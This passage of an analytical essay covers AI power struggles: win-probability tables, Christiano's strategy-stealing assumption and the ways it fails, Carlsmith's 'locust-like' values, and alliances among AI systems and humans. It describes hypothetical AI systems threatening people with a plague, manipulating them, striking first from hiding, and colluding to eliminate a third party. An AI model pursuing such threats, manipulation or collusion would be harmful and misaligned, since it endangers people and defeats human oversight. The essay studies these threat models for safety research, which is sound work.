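| 0.5 | 91% | 99% | 55% | 63% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 99% | 69% | 56% |

The 99 groups together win 99 percent of the time whatever r is, because they and their opponent are 100 equal contestants. Dividing therefore helps a very large side when r is below 1, but staying united is better when r is above 1. If both sides divide into groups of the same size, each side's chance of winning again equals its share of the resources.

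So if parties can divide freely, a value of r below 1 in a contest between two players does not necessarily help the weaker side. In most of the games r was below 1, but a chess program cannot enter a match as 99 separate players. An AI that acts through many independent agents might be able to divide in a similar way, as long as its agents do not all share the same flaws.

### How strategy stealing could fail

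Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. In a comment on his essay, Lukas Finnveden groups most of them under three causes.

Some goals may be easier to pursue than others. Christiano's greatest worry is that developers will learn to build capable AI systems before they learn to make them pursue human goals. Institutions that aim at easily measured targets may also outgrow those with subtler aims. Simple ideologies may be more persuasive, and AI systems with explicit goals may cooperate more easily with one another.

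People also want more than influence over the distant future. They need to stay alive, so an AI can threaten them with a plague that would not harm it. They want to keep talking to one another, which exposes them to manipulation. And they want to use some of their resources now.

Finally, the prize may not have a fixed size. A party with 1 percent of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and a majority that wants the world to survive cannot make the same threat. A fight would then destroy the entire prize, so every possible split lies within what Fearon calls the bargaining range. A reckless party can also take risks that others would refuse.

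Christiano is less worried about the remaining two failures. Later generations may not share the values of the people who saved resources for them, and some of our influence might come through simulations of civilisations like ours.

He still considers the assumption a good enough approximation to start from. A majority does not always have to copy what a minority does, because it can sometimes stop the minority instead. For example, if an AI gained influence by saving while everyone else spent, the majority could tax savings.

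Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that an AI might follow a plan too subtle for humans to recognise, let alone copy. Christiano replied that the humans' own AI would need only an equally good method for finding plans, without having to see the plan itself. His reply depends on solving the first problem on his list.

Critics object that where attack is much easier than defence, a group with well under 1 percent of the world's resources might eliminate everyone else in a single strike. The victims could not copy the group's strategy afterwards because they would be dead. Defenders of the assumption answer that it only requires an equally good strategy to exist, and the majority could also have struck first. But the majority may not know that it has an enemy, and most of its members would not want to strike at all. If 100 equal groups were all equally ready to attack, each would win 1 percent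 of the time, in line with its share of resources. If only the hidden group is ready, its share is a poor predictor of its chances.

Joe Carlsmith raised a different problem in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* Suppose an AI has what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, meaning it values nothing except expanding as fast as possible. When it reaches a new galaxy, it burns everything there to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wants to use the galaxy for something else cannot copy this strategy without giving up what they wanted. A small advantage of this kind could eventually outweigh a large initial share. If the locusts' resources multiply each round by a factor 1 percent larger than the other side's, locusts that start with 1 percent of the total will have half of it after about 460 rounds.

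Carlsmith distinguishes this from an arms race, which both sides would end if they could coordinate. Locusts don't want to conserve resources, so there is less to bargain over. He thinks the best futures would probably require limits on such competition, although the power needed to impose them is dangerous too. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 percent. If it does, whoever holds a galaxy could keep the locusts out. At those odds, leaving the locusts alone would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value on average.

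### Alliances and the division of the spoils

With three parties, the chance of winning depends on who fights together. Suppose they have 40, 30 and 30 units of compute and r is 2. If all three fight separately, the largest wins 47 percent of the time and the two smaller ones win 53 percent between them. If the two smaller parties merge, they win 69 percent of the time. If the largest instead merges with one of the smaller parties, they win 84 percent of the time. At r = 0.5, the two smaller parties do better apart, winning 63 percent of the time between them, compared with 55 percent if they merge.

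An alliance also has to divide what it wins, so the ability to commit to a division can decide which alliance forms. If the two smaller parties ally and share equally, each can expect about 35 percent of the prize. The largest party could offer one of them more, but it may be unable to keep its promise. If it fights its smaller ally after their victory, the ally wins that fight only 36 percent of the time, so the ally's overall chance of taking the prize is 30 percent. A smaller party should therefore prefer an ally of its own size. But if the largest party can commit to giving its ally 45 percent of the prize, the ally can expect 38 percent on average and accepts.

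AI systems might avoid the second fight by merging completely. Christiano suggests that AI systems with explicit goals could agree on a compromise between those goals and pursue it together. Humans would find that harder, but he thinks they could pool their influence by holding lotteries or voting on how to use it. Without such arrangements, an alliance may be weaker than its total compute suggests, as Kenkel and Ramsay found for states.

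The possibility of alliances also limits what all three parties can agree on. If r is 1 and fighting causes no losses, the only settlement that no pair can improve on by fighting the third is 40, 30 and 30 percent, which matches the parties' shares of compute. If r is 2 and fighting causes no losses, no settlement is stable, because some pair can always do better by fighting the third party. A stable settlement exists if fighting would cause any pair losses worth at least 13 percent of the prize. When the losses are 13 percent, the largest party gets about 43 percent and each of the others gets a little over 28.

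An agreement that would fail in a single dealing may hold if the parties deal with each other repeatedly. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) studies how promises of future rewards and threats of punishment can discourage groups from breaking away. This works only if the betrayed party or someone else can still punish the group. The threat of punishment would deter two AI systems much less if they could permanently eliminate a third.

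Alliances could also protect humans from stronger AI systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity's position to that of small states, which often gain influence by joining coalitions. They argue that if one AI in ten shares human values, humans are likely to do better among many powerful AI systems than under a single AI that has defeated the rest and has a one in ten chance of sharing those values. But they warn that humans could become casualties in a long conflict among the AI systems.
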